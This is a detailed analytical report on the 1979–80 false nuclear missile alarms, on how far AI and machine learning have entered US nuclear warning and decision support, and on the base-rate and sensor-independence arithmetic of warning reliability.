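| 02:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
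| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The president's emergency aircraft near Washington also taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Defense Department. An officer then ordered it to hold.

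Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. The false attack in November was far more realistic but took only six to eight minutes to resolve, compared with more than half an hour in June. One likely reason is that the Pentagon centre called a conference promptly in November, while in June the first conference began fourteen minutes after the first false missiles appeared.

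It is harder to explain why the duty officer called a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and asks why the officers could not have ended the alarm much earlier. The senators' explanation is plausible in one respect, since the conference ended three minutes after NORAD's formal "no". But calling the conference also escalated the alarm by triggering survival measures, including the launch of the Pacific command post.

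### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later Secretary of Defense, who heard it from Brzezinski. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke him with a call at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called once more to say that other warning systems had not reported any launches.

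The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the alarm that day began at 02:25 and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November, but he may have combined the two incidents.

If the call took place on 3 June, Brzezinski believed the attack was real and was about to wake the president, although the command posts had probably already dismissed the warning. The command posts could compare their screens with sensor data, but Brzezinski had only what Odom told him by telephone. The story is second-hand, and no document cited by the National Security Archive confirms what he was about to do.

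### The alarm returns on 6 June

NORAD tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. It also installed software meant to stop new false warnings. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault returned, and the software failed to stop the false warnings. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the display at the Pentagon centre showed 6 missiles and the one at the alternate centre showed 2,020.

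Two minutes later bomber crews were starting their engines again. After three and a half minutes, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and the missile display conference ended half a minute later. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another thirteen minutes. False numbers kept appearing on the displays for most of that time, which may explain the delay, but by then the officers knew that the system was producing errors. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, confirms that the alarm never reached a threat assessment conference.

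Strategic Air Command reacted even to doubtful warnings because its bombers were vulnerable on the ground. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that nuclear-armed bombers had once stayed in the air around the clock but now waited on runways, so their crews had to get ready at any sign of attack, however unlikely. Brown considered this a modest precaution, and starting the engines was easy to reverse. But it also meant that a random digit could cause crews to ready part of the nuclear force before anyone had decided whether the warning was real.

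Investigators blamed a single 46-cent chip, but a chip that changed zeros into twos could not by itself have produced the false reports of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or 6 missiles on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation mark.

### Similar errors in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had false radar alarms in January 1978 and March 1979 when computers treated training and calibration data as real, much the same mistake NORAD later made. In all three cases, the data was realistic because it was meant to imitate a missile, and the computers processing it were connected to the live warning network.

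In the mid-1970s, a fault in the system that carried commands down to the missile forces produced a false alert order. Only one command centre, at a division, obeyed it, and the rest recognised the mistake.

Podvig thinks the equipment's poor reputation helped, because Soviet operators knew that the warning system often failed and tended to treat odd signals as faults. This suggests that a more reliable system could be more dangerous when it is wrong, because its operators would have less reason to doubt it. But in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown warned Carter that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

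### What the auditors found and what changed

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the auditor of the US Congress, had criticised NORAD's computers since 1978. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the false alarms to mistakes in procedure and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. The GAO considered the November and June failures preventable.

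The 427M system had problems long before the alarms. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard type of military computer that was not designed to process data in real time. It had so little capacity that NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The project was five years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget. The Air Force still accepted the deficient system in September 1979, as GAO later told Congress, two months before the test data reached the live screens.

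Hart and Goldwater partly blamed purchasing rules for the outdated equipment. They complained that the military had to buy warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers, and they asked for an exemption. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. It had examined the system's history in more detail than the senators, whose inquiry focused on the two June alarms.

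NORAD and Strategic Air Command made several changes after the alarms:

- NORAD built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, at a cost of $16 million, so that programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.
- The line-check message received a new format that did not include numbers of missiles.
- New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and a new display let NORAD see what it was sending.
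- Open telephone lines connected the command posts so that officers could quickly identify false displays.
- Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors under most conditions.

These repairs were sensible. The comparison with sensor data mattered most because it did not depend on knowing what had gone wrong, while the other changes mainly addressed failures that had already happened. In 1985 GAO told Congress that "the false events have not stopped", and that NORAD's computers and those of the other command posts still did not process data identically.

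### The normal accident argument

GAO treated the false alarms as the result of bad management. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about such failures, arguing that some systems are so complex that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. If such a system is also tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, people may have no time to stop it. Perrow called serious accidents in these systems "normal" because the system's structure will eventually produce one even if everybody is careful. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they make the system more complex.

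Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied this idea to nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor quoted by the Council for a Livable World, likewise described the American and Soviet warning systems as so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one part could be "amplified throughout the entire system".

The 1980 alarms fit the theory well. NORAD sent the line-check message to make sure that real warnings would get through, but it became the source of false ones. An aircraft also took off as a result of the conference that was supposed to end the alarm.

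Sagan worried most that a false alarm would coincide with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, this could have led nervous officers to launch bombers, or worse. Such a coincidence was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the June alarm, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One seemed at first to be on a path that could reach the United States, and officers called a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites would have been detecting real launches, so officers could not have dismissed the false numbers on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing.

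Sagan also thought officials learned too little from these incidents, because they blamed a cheap chip or one person's mistake and avoided asking whether the system was badly designed. This criticism is only partly fair. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers, and ordered a review of the whole warning system. But he, Hart and Goldwater all remained confident that people would catch any errors the machines made.

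Their confidence had some basis. After the November alarm, Brown wrote that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The senators concluded that "the total system worked properly" in June because people had corrected the machines. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, satellites helped to resolve three of four major alarms by showing no sign of a massive attack. None of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to a missile attack conference.

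The defenders are right that none of these alarms came close to causing a launch. However, the American checks worked under favourable conditions. Command posts could separately view data from some of the sensors, and those data showed no attack. A few such successes cannot show how the checks would perform in a crisis, with real missiles in the air. The normal accident argument, for its part, is hard to disprove. Its supporters can count every error that someone catches as a near miss, and the theory does not predict how often a catastrophe should occur.

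### When officers have a checklist and a doubtful screen

Hart and Goldwater thought checklists were useful to people who would have to act under extreme pressure, but they doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers recognised the June data as false. They worried that the command posts might be too busy looking for the source of an error to deal with a real attack that followed.

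Podvig thinks instead that the officers let the checklist override their judgment. They had sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He thinks it might have helped if the list had included the option "I don't trust this thing". In his view, procedures written on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute will push officers towards treating an error as a possible attack.

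The officers do not seem to have been fooled, though. Brown reported that they suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Strategic Air Command's rules required them to act whether or not they believed the warning, so the screen influenced their actions mainly through those rules. This strengthens Podvig's case against relying on a "human in the loop" in one way, because sceptical officers still sent crews to their bombers twice in four days.

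Podvig then imagines the same officers looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. In 1980 they could see that the numbers made no sense and that the command posts disagreed. An AI system might give every command post the same plausible account of an attack, as the test data did in November 1979. Officers could still call NORAD, but Podvig points out that this might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

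## Where AI is used in nuclear warning and decision support today

In the United States, rule-based software has helped detect missiles for decades, and machine learning has begun to appear alongside it. Officials have described much more that they would like to add. No public evidence shows that American commanders have an AI system like the one Podvig imagines, which would give them its own account of an attack.

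Writers disagree about how much AI nuclear systems contain partly because they use the term for different things. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces the automation of American warning back to SAGE, a 1950s air defence network whose large computers processed radar data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, who broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. But according to the summary, the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, and was probably also exploring machine learning. The summary leaves open whether it was considering generative AI, software such as large language models that produces new text or images. A claim that nuclear systems already use AI may therefore refer only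 to programmed rules, such as the preset threshold on a 1970s satellite.

### Finding missiles in the data

Missile warning still depends mainly on rule-based software. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that identifies a launch and its trajectory from satellite or radar data, then sends the result to human operators to validate. Planners have historically preferred programs whose reasoning they can predict and verify, and fixed rules always produce the same output from the same input.

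The best-documented machine-learning project in American missile warning removes false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of a single object. According to the Space Force announcement *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), personnel were following more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. A team led by Anita McCorvey, who manages upkeep of the warning satellites, proposed software that would learn from operating records to distinguish real tracks from false ones. The software assesses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, as the data arrive. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and none of the real ones.

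The two headline figures are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, they imply only about five real events a month, which seems low at a time when Russia was regularly firing missiles at Ukraine, so the figures may count different things. The false tracks were also much less serious than the false alarms of 1979 or 1983. Operators had to review and dismiss them, but most would never have led to a conference. On the announced figures, an 80 percent cut would still leave about 1,300 false tracks a month.

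The project had a budget of $5.4 million, and the Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that it would go into use that year in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that succeeded the Defense Support Program. It is unclear whether it did. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still said only that Northrop Grumman had been developing the software in 2024 and that it could help "if successful".

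McCorvey said she wanted to reduce what operators had to read and evaluate, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". Until now operators have rejected false tracks themselves, but with such software they would not see the tracks it had already removed.

Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. That work is for shooting missiles down, although missile defence and missile warning share some sensors.

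### Combining data from many sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture. Rule-based software already does some of this for American early warning. Mishra and Reiner give a newer example, NORAD's Pathfinder system, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be kept in separate systems, and NORAD says its operators can now assess threats faster. But NORAD also watches for aircraft, and Mishra and Reiner do not show that Pathfinder helps assess ballistic missile attacks.

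The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes satellite warnings with one called FORGE. Sodders explains in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE should gather data from old and new satellites and ground sensors, combine them and send them out quickly. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data-processing software for use at a warning squadron in Colorado. It is unclear whether FORGE uses machine learning, since combining data faster does not require it.

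A more ambitious project was still only a request for proposals in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wanted AI software to turn scattered data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The specification, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, lists live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports as inputs. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes.

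DIU also wants the software to distinguish objects that are close together and attribute events to particular actors or weapons. It should give each alert a confidence score and show the reasoning and the source of the data. Human operators would get visual displays, and automated command-and-control systems would receive the data directly. DIU wants alerts that could support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process.

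The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) project is a tool for identifying space and missile threats, not a nuclear launch system, and its specification does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as part of missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use a limited supply of interceptors. The tool could still affect nuclear warning if officers who assess possible nuclear attacks later received its alerts, but DIU has not announced any plan to send them.

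Even then, the speed requirement would probably make little difference to a president. In Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between the first detection and the first report of confidence in an attack. Getting data onto a screen in two seconds would not shorten that interval much unless the software also took over some of the officers' assessment. The confidence scores could have more influence, although a high score does not guarantee that an attack is real, as the moon alarm at Thule showed.

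### Planning options and advising leaders

Decision support is software that sorts, summarises or recommends but does not itself give the order. Strategic Command has become much more open about using AI for this. In its 2018 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised new technology to support presidential decisions without mentioning AI, as Mishra and Reiner point out. By October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, was saying it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

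The following month, Cotton gave the example of a president asking for something to be done. The staff might need a couple of hours to work out how, and Cotton wanted to offer options in a couple of minutes. AI could also help the command process intelligence and keep track of the state of its forces. Cotton said that Strategic Command did not have, and never would have, a machine like the one in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war.

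Faster planning of this kind would help mainly in a slow crisis. A president responding to an apparent missile attack would choose from the prepared options in the nuclear football, and staff would have little time to design new ones, whatever software they had.

In a 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, Cotton wrote that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot complete an action without a person's approval. He also asked for more data scientists and referred to a gap that the command still had to bridge, which shows that adoption was at an early stage. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described the Pentagon as replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, modernising NC3, and integrating AI and autonomous systems,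 all at the same time.

Mishra and Reiner read the change in official language as a sign that AI integration is gaining momentum. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrates on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp's view deserves more weight on the pace of adoption because it is more recent and concerns the Pentagon's actual priorities, while Mishra and Reiner rely heavily on statements of intent. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

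Hays also describes tools that might come later, such as software that simulates how an adversary would react to an American move. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop put predicting an adversary's behaviour among the riskier uses. They thought AI was most useful where there was plenty of real data, a clear measure of success and time for people to check the result, none of which exist in a nuclear crisis.

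### Routing messages and maintaining missiles

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bombers and land-based missiles, told a 2025 conference that AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He expected signals to travel by so many routes, some of them compromised, that a human operator could not pick the safest, TWZ reports. This is a proposal, and Hays warns that such software might accidentally leave out a key decision-maker when it reroutes messages. Scharre and Depp say that work on AI to protect NC3 against cyberattacks is further along, but they give no details.

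Specialists worry least about the use of AI for maintenance. In a notice on 24 July 2026, the US Air Force asked companies for an AI agent (software that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision) to bring together data on its Minuteman III missiles. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the data was spread across about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives. Earlier attempts to centralise it had failed, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The first phase would cover only unclassified but sensitive data, and the notice describes no role for AI in launching or operating the missiles. The Air Force needs better records because the missiles entered service in 1970 and some may have to last until 2050.

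Old equipment also limits the use of AI elsewhere in NC3. Engineers are only now replacing many analogue components with digital ones, and it is unclear how much of the modernisation budget will go to AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that much of the system was too old to run AI in operations, and that this gave the government time to decide where AI belonged. They knew of no official guidance for that decision. A background paper for the workshop warned that AI might enter NC3 without an explicit decision, as ordinary computing comes to depend on it.

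The table shows the state of each use in the United States, as far as public sources allow.

| Function | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processing | Rule-based software in use; machine learning unknown | Federation of American Scientists |
| Tracking and classification | Rule-based software in use; machine learning to remove false tracks in development by 2023, current use unknown | Mishra and Reiner; Sodders |
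| Sensor fusion | Rule-based software in use for early warning; Pathfinder in use at NORAD; threat synthesis tool proposed | Federation of American Scientists; Mishra and Reiner; DIU |
| Intelligence analysis | In use in conventional operations; extent of its influence on nuclear decisions unknown | Scharre and Depp |
| Planning of options | Decision-support tools in development; current use unknown | TWZ |
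| Communications | Cybersecurity uses in development; message routing proposed | Scharre and Depp; TWZ |
| Maintenance | AI agent for Minuteman III data proposed | Breaking Defense |
| Generative AI anywhere in NC3 | Unknown | Federation of American Scientists |

### Other nuclear states

Other governments have mostly made statements about who decides on nuclear use, which give little information about their software. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements of this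 kind. Russia is the exception, though its published doctrine reserves the decision for the president.

Most of what analysts write about Chinese systems is inference, and nothing described here identifies a system in use. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop heard that China was moving towards "intelligent warfare" under a more centralised command, though little public information supported this. China might want AI to protect its nuclear forces. If American software became good at finding mobile missile launchers in images, Chinese software might predict where American sensors would look and help to hide the launchers. Chinese opinion on military AI seems divided, and Xi Jinping may be less enthusiastic than his armed forces. He would also have to trust a machine's judgment after concentrating so much power in his own hands.

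Russia's Perimeter system, often the starting point for speculation, is poor evidence that Russia uses machine learning now, because its proposed automatic mode needed only simple rules. Britain and France keep most of their weapons on submarines, so they probably have less reason than the United States to speed up warning, though that is also an inference. Even less public information is available on India and Pakistan. Missiles could cross between them in a few minutes, which might make faster warning attractive, but this does not show that either has a programme.

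Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. This fits the public record on launch decisions but seems too strong for NC3 as a whole. Missile-warning satellites are part of American NC3, and the Space Force had already paid for machine learning to process their data. Cotton had also told Congress that Strategic Command saw opportunities to adopt AI in the nuclear systems.

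### How conventional systems affect nuclear decisions

AI can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Shanahan once led Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance data. He considers this indirect influence harder to control than automated launch, which governments can simply forbid, and he calls the spread of AI into systems adjacent to NC3 "all but certain".

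Nuclear commanders depend on intelligence from other organisations. For example, GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Strategic Command uses data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to inform its leaders. The US military already uses AI to process intelligence in conventional operations, and in the 2026 war against Iran it used AI to identify possible targets, which greatly reduced targeting time, according to Agahi. These tools could also contribute to a report that later reaches a nuclear commander.

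Suppose image-recognition software reports that an adversary's mobile missiles have left their bases. An analyst includes this in an assessment of the adversary's intentions, a second agency repeats the assessment, and Strategic Command's staff include it in their daily briefing. A few hours later, a satellite reports several launches. The officers on the conference call to assess this warning may never have seen the original images, but they now expect an attack and may be more likely to believe the warning. If the software had mistaken lorries for launchers, an error in conventional intelligence would have made a false alarm more convincing.

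This example is hypothetical, but expectations influenced a real decision in 1983, when Petrov doubted the alarm partly because he did not expect a surprise attack. An officer who had just read that the other side was dispersing its missiles would have had less reason to doubt it. Dual phenomenology would still protect against a false launch report, but it would not correct a mistaken belief about the adversary's intentions.

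Shanahan worries especially that decision-makers may not know AI has shaped the information they receive. American agencies have been testing large language models, and an analyst could use one to summarise reports on a subject that seems unrelated to nuclear weapons. If other analysts then use the summary, the model's role may go unnoticed. Strategic Command could forbid such models on its own networks and still receive conclusions they helped produce.

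The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the greater danger lies in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. According to the article, AI is entering the systems that predict launches and choose what to attack to prevent them. The argument draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, and tools for finding conventional targets could plausibly find nuclear ones too. But the article moves quickly from the use of AI in Iran to its arrival in the nuclear arsenal, which success in Iran does not establish.

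### The benefits that supporters expect

Supporters mainly hope that AI will provide better information in the few minutes available. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, then combine the result with other data. American warning systems already compared heat signatures in 1980, so any gain would have to come from using more features or recognising patterns that nobody had written rules for.

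AI might also notice unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Agahi finds this especially useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. Such monitoring would not have caught the NORAD fault of June 1980, which was in the message equipment, not the sensors. NORAD later added a software check for outgoing messages, which did not need AI.

Some also hope that AI will give leaders more time. Hays expects that clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more advisers. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared instead that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions and speed up the whole conflict. They also pointed out that a government can gain time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine. A policy of riding out an attack, for example, would gain far more time than software could. As far as the participants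 knew, the government had no method for comparing AI with such alternatives.

Neuman defended the use of AI on competitive grounds, saying that without it "we're going to lose". He considered the speed of data processing its most critical benefit. He also warned that an AI system is only as good as its data, and that people could not tell whether its output was right if the data were corrupt. He proposed keeping a human in the loop to make sure the data were right, but that seems to require the check he had just described as impossible.

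The case for AI is stronger in less urgent work, where engineers and inspectors usually have time to check a result before anyone acts on it. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same 2025 conference that AI could reduce unexpected interruptions by using past data to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Shanahan expects AI to help with warhead design, weapon safety and the monitoring of arms control agreements.

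### How far reliance on AI has grown

Official interest in AI for nuclear systems has increased since 2018. Strategic Command now says openly that it will use AI, the Space Force has funded machine learning for missile warning, and the Air Force wants an AI agent to manage missile data. But interest and spending do not show that the systems rely on AI, in the sense that they would work much worse without it.

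The United States has long relied on rule-based automation for nuclear warning, because people could not sort the readings from thousands of infrared detectors by hand. There is no comparable public evidence of reliance on machine learning, since the main project may or may not be in service. Dependence on AI seems to be growing faster in conventional intelligence. AI's effect on nuclear decisions is likely to grow too, but nobody has publicly traced a nuclear assessment to an AI system's output.

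Secrecy hides much of what outsiders would need to judge these systems, including how often the software makes mistakes in operation, what the planning tools recommend and whether a language model has helped write a commander's briefing. Secrecy also affects how governments see each other. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop warned that a state might assume the worst about an adversary, for instance that it had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch system. They reported that the United States and China each already assumed the other was combining AI with its nuclear forces in ways that could harm them.

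## When automatic detection reduces false alarms and when it adds them

The error rates of real warning systems are secret, but simple arithmetic shows how rare errors would have to be before a leader should believe a warning. A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real launch, and its detection threshold affects how often it does each.

### The detection threshold

A detector turns each reading into a number, such as the brightness of a spot or a classifier's score, and reports a possible launch when the number passes a threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real launches. Engineers often fix a tolerable false-alarm rate first, then look for the detector that catches the most real targets at that rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

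A large missile is easy to detect even when the sensor is set to give very few false alarms. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates what an infrared sensor in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, could detect with a false-alarm probability of one in a million. The signal from an ICBM's plume would be about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise, so the sensor would almost never miss it. The signal from the airframe of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, would be only about eight times as strong as the noise, but the sensor would still detect it about 99.9 percent of the time.

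A warning satellite takes so many readings that even a low error rate produces many false detections. A Defense Support Program satellite took about 200 million readings in each ten-second sweep, at one per square kilometre. About 200 false detections would occur in each sweep if noise caused one per million readings, which is one reason to check whether a bright spot moves. Sunlit clouds are a harder problem than noise because their signal is real and strong, so a threshold chosen to exclude noise will not exclude them.

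Changing a detector's threshold trades false alarms against missed targets, while a better detector can reduce both. In *HyTBE*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven neural networks on infrared images from a dataset that was not used to train them. One network found 92 percent of the targets and wrongly flagged 126 pixels per million. Another found 79 percent and wrongly flagged 33 per million, so choosing between the two means choosing which error to accept. But two other networks each found about 85 percent of the targets, one with 56 false pixels per million and the other with 369. A claim that AI reduces false alarms therefore means little without the share of real targets missed at the same setting.

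The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Acting on a warning makes sense when the probability of an attack, multiplied by the harm from ignoring a real one, exceeds the probability of a false alarm multiplied by the harm from acting on it. Sending crews to their bombers does little harm and can be reversed, so even a small chance of attack might justify it. Launching missiles would require a far higher probability, especially if enough submarines would survive to retaliate later.

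In the 1950s, theorists worked out how to calculate the best threshold for detecting a signal in noise. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses the same trade-off between false alarms and missed signals to model when intelligence analysts should issue alerts, but it does not adopt the earlier formula. That formula requires the designer to know in advance how readings vary with and without a signal, and assumes that these patterns never change. Engineers can measure a warning sensor's noise, but they have no sample of readings from a nuclear attack.

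### How likely a warning is to be real

If attacks are rare enough, even a good detector will give mostly false warnings. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is real:

P(attack | warning) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate, the probability of an attack in a given period before any sensor has reported. The detection rate d is the probability that the system reports an attack when there is one, and the false alarm rate f is the probability that it reports one when there isn't. The top of the fraction is the probability of a real warning, and the bottom is the probability of any warning, real or false.

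Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system has a 99% chance of detecting an attack and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a day without one. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure the chance of an attack. A false alarm every 100 days is not far from the American record in 1979 and 1980, when the threat assessment conference met four times in eighteen months. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, the system would face an average of one attack and almost certainly report it. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so any one warning would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

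The inputs vary across the table, but the results all assume that a second sensor always confirms a real attack and that the officers treat a warning as valid only if both sensors report it.

| Illustrative case | Chance of attack that day (p) | Chance of a false warning that day | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
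| Same, with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Ordinary day, with an independent second sensor that falsely confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 9% |
| Ordinary day, with a second sensor that falsely confirms half the false alarms because of shared software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 9% |
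| Crisis, with the independent second sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 99% |
| Crisis, with the shared software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | About 17% |

The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies it to systems that flag suspects among a large number of innocent people, and calls the result the "base-rate trap". Catching more real attacks barely helps, because raising d from 0.99 to 1 still leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance that one sensor's warning on an ordinary day is real. Reducing false alarms helps more, but such a warning would be more likely real than false only if false alarms came less than once in about 2,700 years, and no trial on a live system could last long enough to confirm a rate that low.

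In the table, a crisis raises the chance that a warning is real to about 9 percent, the same as adding a second sensor does. An officer who believes that an attack is a thousand times more likely than usual should therefore trust one sensor as much as they would normally trust two. If that belief came from a mistaken intelligence report, the officer would be relying on an error in place of a second sensor. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when the other side is moving forces, testing missiles or jamming radars. If they became ten times as common, the 9 percent for one sensor in a crisis would fall to about 1 percent.

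The formula treats all warnings alike, but the details of a warning can make it more or less believable. Petrov doubted a warning that showed only five missiles, and the random numbers of June 1980 did not look like a sensible attack plan. In principle, an analyst could use a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of warning, with a very low rate for detailed reports of a mass attack. But the training data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 looked like a mass attack, so that rate is not zero, and one case is too few to estimate it.

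### When the second sensor is not independent

Dual phenomenology explains the jump from 1 in 10,000 to 9 percent. That improvement depends on how often the second sensor confirms the first sensor's false alarms. The second sensor's own false alarm rate is a safe substitute for that figure only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons.

Even a few shared causes of false alarms can undo most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred comes from something like the Norwegian research rocket, which both sensors would report. The second sensor still filters out nearly all the others, but the chance that a warning from both sensors is real on an ordinary day falls from 9 percent to under 1 percent, because shared causes now produce most of the confirmed false alarms.

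Software can also become a shared cause of errors in more than one sensor. Saltini and colleagues describe an American system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, that combines and analyses raw sensor feeds to characterise a threat. Matching satellite detections with radar tracks filters out false alarms, but a match counts as confirmation only if each sensor made its detection independently. If a single model took in both feeds and produced one score, a strong false signal from the satellite could lead it to classify a faint radar echo as a missile. Officers would then see the two sensors in agreement, even though the radar had not detected a missile on its own.

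Keeping two separate models may not prevent shared mistakes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common way to check a neural network, which is to train a second one and see where the two disagree. If both have the same design and training data, they may make the same errors when conditions change, and comparing them will not reveal those errors. A satellite classifier and a radar classifier would at least take in different data, but if developers trained both on one simulation of how an enemy would attack, both could be wrong about anything the simulation left out.

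An officer can also count the same intelligence twice. Saltini and colleagues write that analytical tools compare missile tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine. An officer who gets a high score from such a tool, and who has also read a report that the other side is mobilising, might treat them as two separate reasons to believe the warning, even though the score could draw on that same report.

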